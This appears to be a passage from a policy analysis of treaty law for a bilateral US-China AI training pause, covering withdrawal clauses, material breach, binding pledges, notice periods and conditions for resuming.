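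The United States called Russia's 2023 suspension of New START invalid and withheld some of its own treaty data as a countermeasure. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and the State Department judged that it probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023. A similar promise would give much less assurance in an AI pause, because states can count missile launchers by satellite but can't see what chips are computing that way. The parties should treat any suspension of inspections as a breach, even if the suspending state promises to respect the limits.

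#### Why nobody reviews the decision

The clause lets a party leave if "it decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Under the rejected 1962 draft, a state that wanted to leave could have called a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that a withdrawing state must send its notice and reasons to the Security Council because the NPT's negotiators wanted some outside check. Brazil objected in 1968 that the council should have no part in withdrawals. At a 2005 conference, the United States itself called withdrawal a "sovereign right".

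The UN Security Council can act against a withdrawal that threatens international peace, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Few governments would let foreigners decide whether their country's survival was at stake, so negotiators can achieve more by focusing on the notice period than by looking for an outside body to review withdrawals.

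### Ending the pause for the rival's breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty in a way the convention doesn't allow, or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". In a two-party treaty, the other state may then suspend or terminate all or part of the agreement. If there are more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret breakout would.

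The second kind of material breach depends more on which rule the rival broke than on how badly. A training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could qualify, because the purpose of the pause is to limit training. Submitting a chip register a week late probably would not. The parties could dispute whether refusing to admit inspectors qualifies, so the agreement should list it as a material breach.

Repudiation means declaring oneself free of the pause without using a lawful exit. Proper notice of withdrawal is not repudiation, so the other side stays bound throughout the notice period, even while it watches the withdrawing side prepare to leave.

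Under Article 65, a state that wants to end a treaty must notify the other parties in writing and explain why. It must normally give them at least three months to object. If one objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, for example through negotiation or arbitration. The United States has never ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice said in the Danube dam case that these procedures generally reflect customary law. Hungary had announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty in six days, because Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river. The court held that this was premature, since Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the water that October. By the same reasoning, gathering chips for a forbidden training run would not be a material breach unless the pause agreement separately prohibited it.

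Three months is also too long for AI. The hidden chips in the Chinese factory could finish their 72-day run before Washington's notice expired. Article 65 allows less time in cases of "special urgency", but the two sides would argue about whether this case qualified. Writing shorter deadlines into the pause agreement would be safer.

### When a public pledge binds

These treaty rules would not apply if the pause consisted only of public pledges, but a pledge can still create a legal obligation. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and ministers announced several times that after that year's series France would test only underground. The court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements bound France, so the court no longer needed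 to decide the case. It held that a public declaration is binding if the state intends to be bound, even when no other state accepts the declaration or offers anything in return.

The ruling contradicts Tsarapkin's 1962 claim that a state may drop a unilateral pledge whenever it likes. But an American or Chinese pledge to pause would be harder to treat as legally binding. In 1986 the court considered a statement by Mali's president about accepting a commission's findings on the country's border with Burkina Faso. It found that the statement created no legal obligation, because the two countries could have signed an ordinary reciprocal agreement and had not. The United States and China could sign one too, so a judge might conclude that they chose pledges because they did not want to be legally bound.

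The two governments could remove this doubt by stating in each pledge whether it is legally binding and what would end it. They would also need to specify exactly what each pledge covers. When France prepared to test underground again in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. A pledge to stop pre-training would similarly leave a state free to post-train.

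### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues keeps the supreme-interest clause but makes withdrawal very burdensome. A departing state must give the technical body 12 months' notice. During that time, it must hand over all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it remains exposed to Article XII's protective actions, including military strikes, if it tries to build superintelligence. Unlike most of the treaties in the table, the draft does not require the state to give its reasons.

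Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of chips goes beyond the precedents they found. They want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT, after which it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The closest parallel is a 2005 European Union proposal, which Bunn and Timerbaev describe. It would have required a state leaving the NPT to freeze nuclear equipment acquired from other countries, so that inspectors could oversee its dismantling or return. The MIRI draft, by contrast, covers a state's own industry.

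A great power probably wouldn't accept Article XV, which would require it to give up its chips before leaving the agreement. If the United States wanted to leave because a country outside the agreement was close to building superintelligence, it would first lose the chips it needed to respond, even though a supreme-interest clause exists for such emergencies. Supporters could reply that the rule binds China equally, and that governments frightened enough to sign the agreement would not want any state to leave with its chips. But the rule would be hard to enforce against either country. Each has a veto on the executive council, so the United States could block any arrangement for taking its chips. The threat of strikes would also be less believable against a nuclear power.

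Making lawful withdrawal this difficult could also encourage states to withdraw unlawfully. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs.

#### Whether 12 months is the right notice

A long notice period protects the states that stay in the pause. In Gan's example, the time a country has to respond to a breakout falls below six months by the end of the second year, so 12 months' notice would be more than enough if the departing state kept to the limits and admitted inspectors until the notice period ended.

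Finke recommends four months' notice because a state might be leaving to keep up with an outsider. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months. If an outsider built one that quickly and then trained a model on it for a month, a party that gave notice when construction began would be bound for another seven months under the MIRI draft. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

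The two periods address different dangers, so the parties could use both. Notice would normally be 12 months, but four months would be enough if the technical body confirmed that an outsider had the chips to exceed the limit. The pause should end for both sides on the same day. Otherwise, the state that stayed would have to keep pausing while its rival trained.

### Agreeing to resume

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most mainly regulate how a single state can leave. Finke then graded the accuracy and verifiability of seven approaches to relaxing limits on AI. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether AI has become safe enough to develop, and verifiable if everyone can tell when the parties have met it.

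| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
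| Setting the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause incidents on purpose.

Safety progress is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody has yet agreed on a good test for it. Finke describes an example in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If two governments had tied resumption to the first result, they would have resumed too early.

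Finke therefore recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed its members to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. In Finke's version, the limits on AI would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

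Both governments would have to accept those conditions. If they still disagreed after five years, they could jointly decide to extend the pause by two years or end it. The proposal doesn't settle what happens if they can't agree on that either. If the pause then expires, a government that wants to race can get its way by rejecting everything, and if it continues, so can a government that is content with the pause. Finke also warns that developers who expected the pause to expire could spend its last years getting ready to race. Automatic six-month extensions, up to two years, would give neither side everything it wanted.

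#### If only one side thinks AI is safe

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has asked supporters of a pause what condition would have to be met to end it and who would decide. He also asks, in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, what happens if one party believes it has met the condition and the other disagrees.

Under the MIRI draft, the pause would continue if the governments disagreed about whether the condition for ending it had been met. The draft sets no end date, provides for a review conference every three years, and allows only the executive council to amend it, by consensus. These terms protect a government that is still worried, but a rival that thinks the condition has been met can leave only through Article XV. If either government could instead declare the condition met, it could leave without notice whenever it liked.

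The parties could also let experts decide when to end the pause. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarizes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes would start the pause. The same institutes could also decide when to end it, but the American and Chinese institutes might disagree for the same reasons as their governments. A joint team could at least run tests both sides had agreed on, using both countries' models, which would narrow the dispute to what the results mean.

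A more workable approach is to raise the limit in steps and let each government delay a step but not block it. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in four equal steps means multiplying the limit by about 3.2 each time. If each delay lasted six months, a government that objected to every step could hold up the process by two years in total. Each step would also give both governments new evidence about whether the more capable models were safe.

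An objection that eventually expires would not satisfy a government that thought the next step could be an irreversible mistake. It might accept a longer delay for larger training runs, such as six months for steps up to 10^25 FLOP and two years for each step beyond that.
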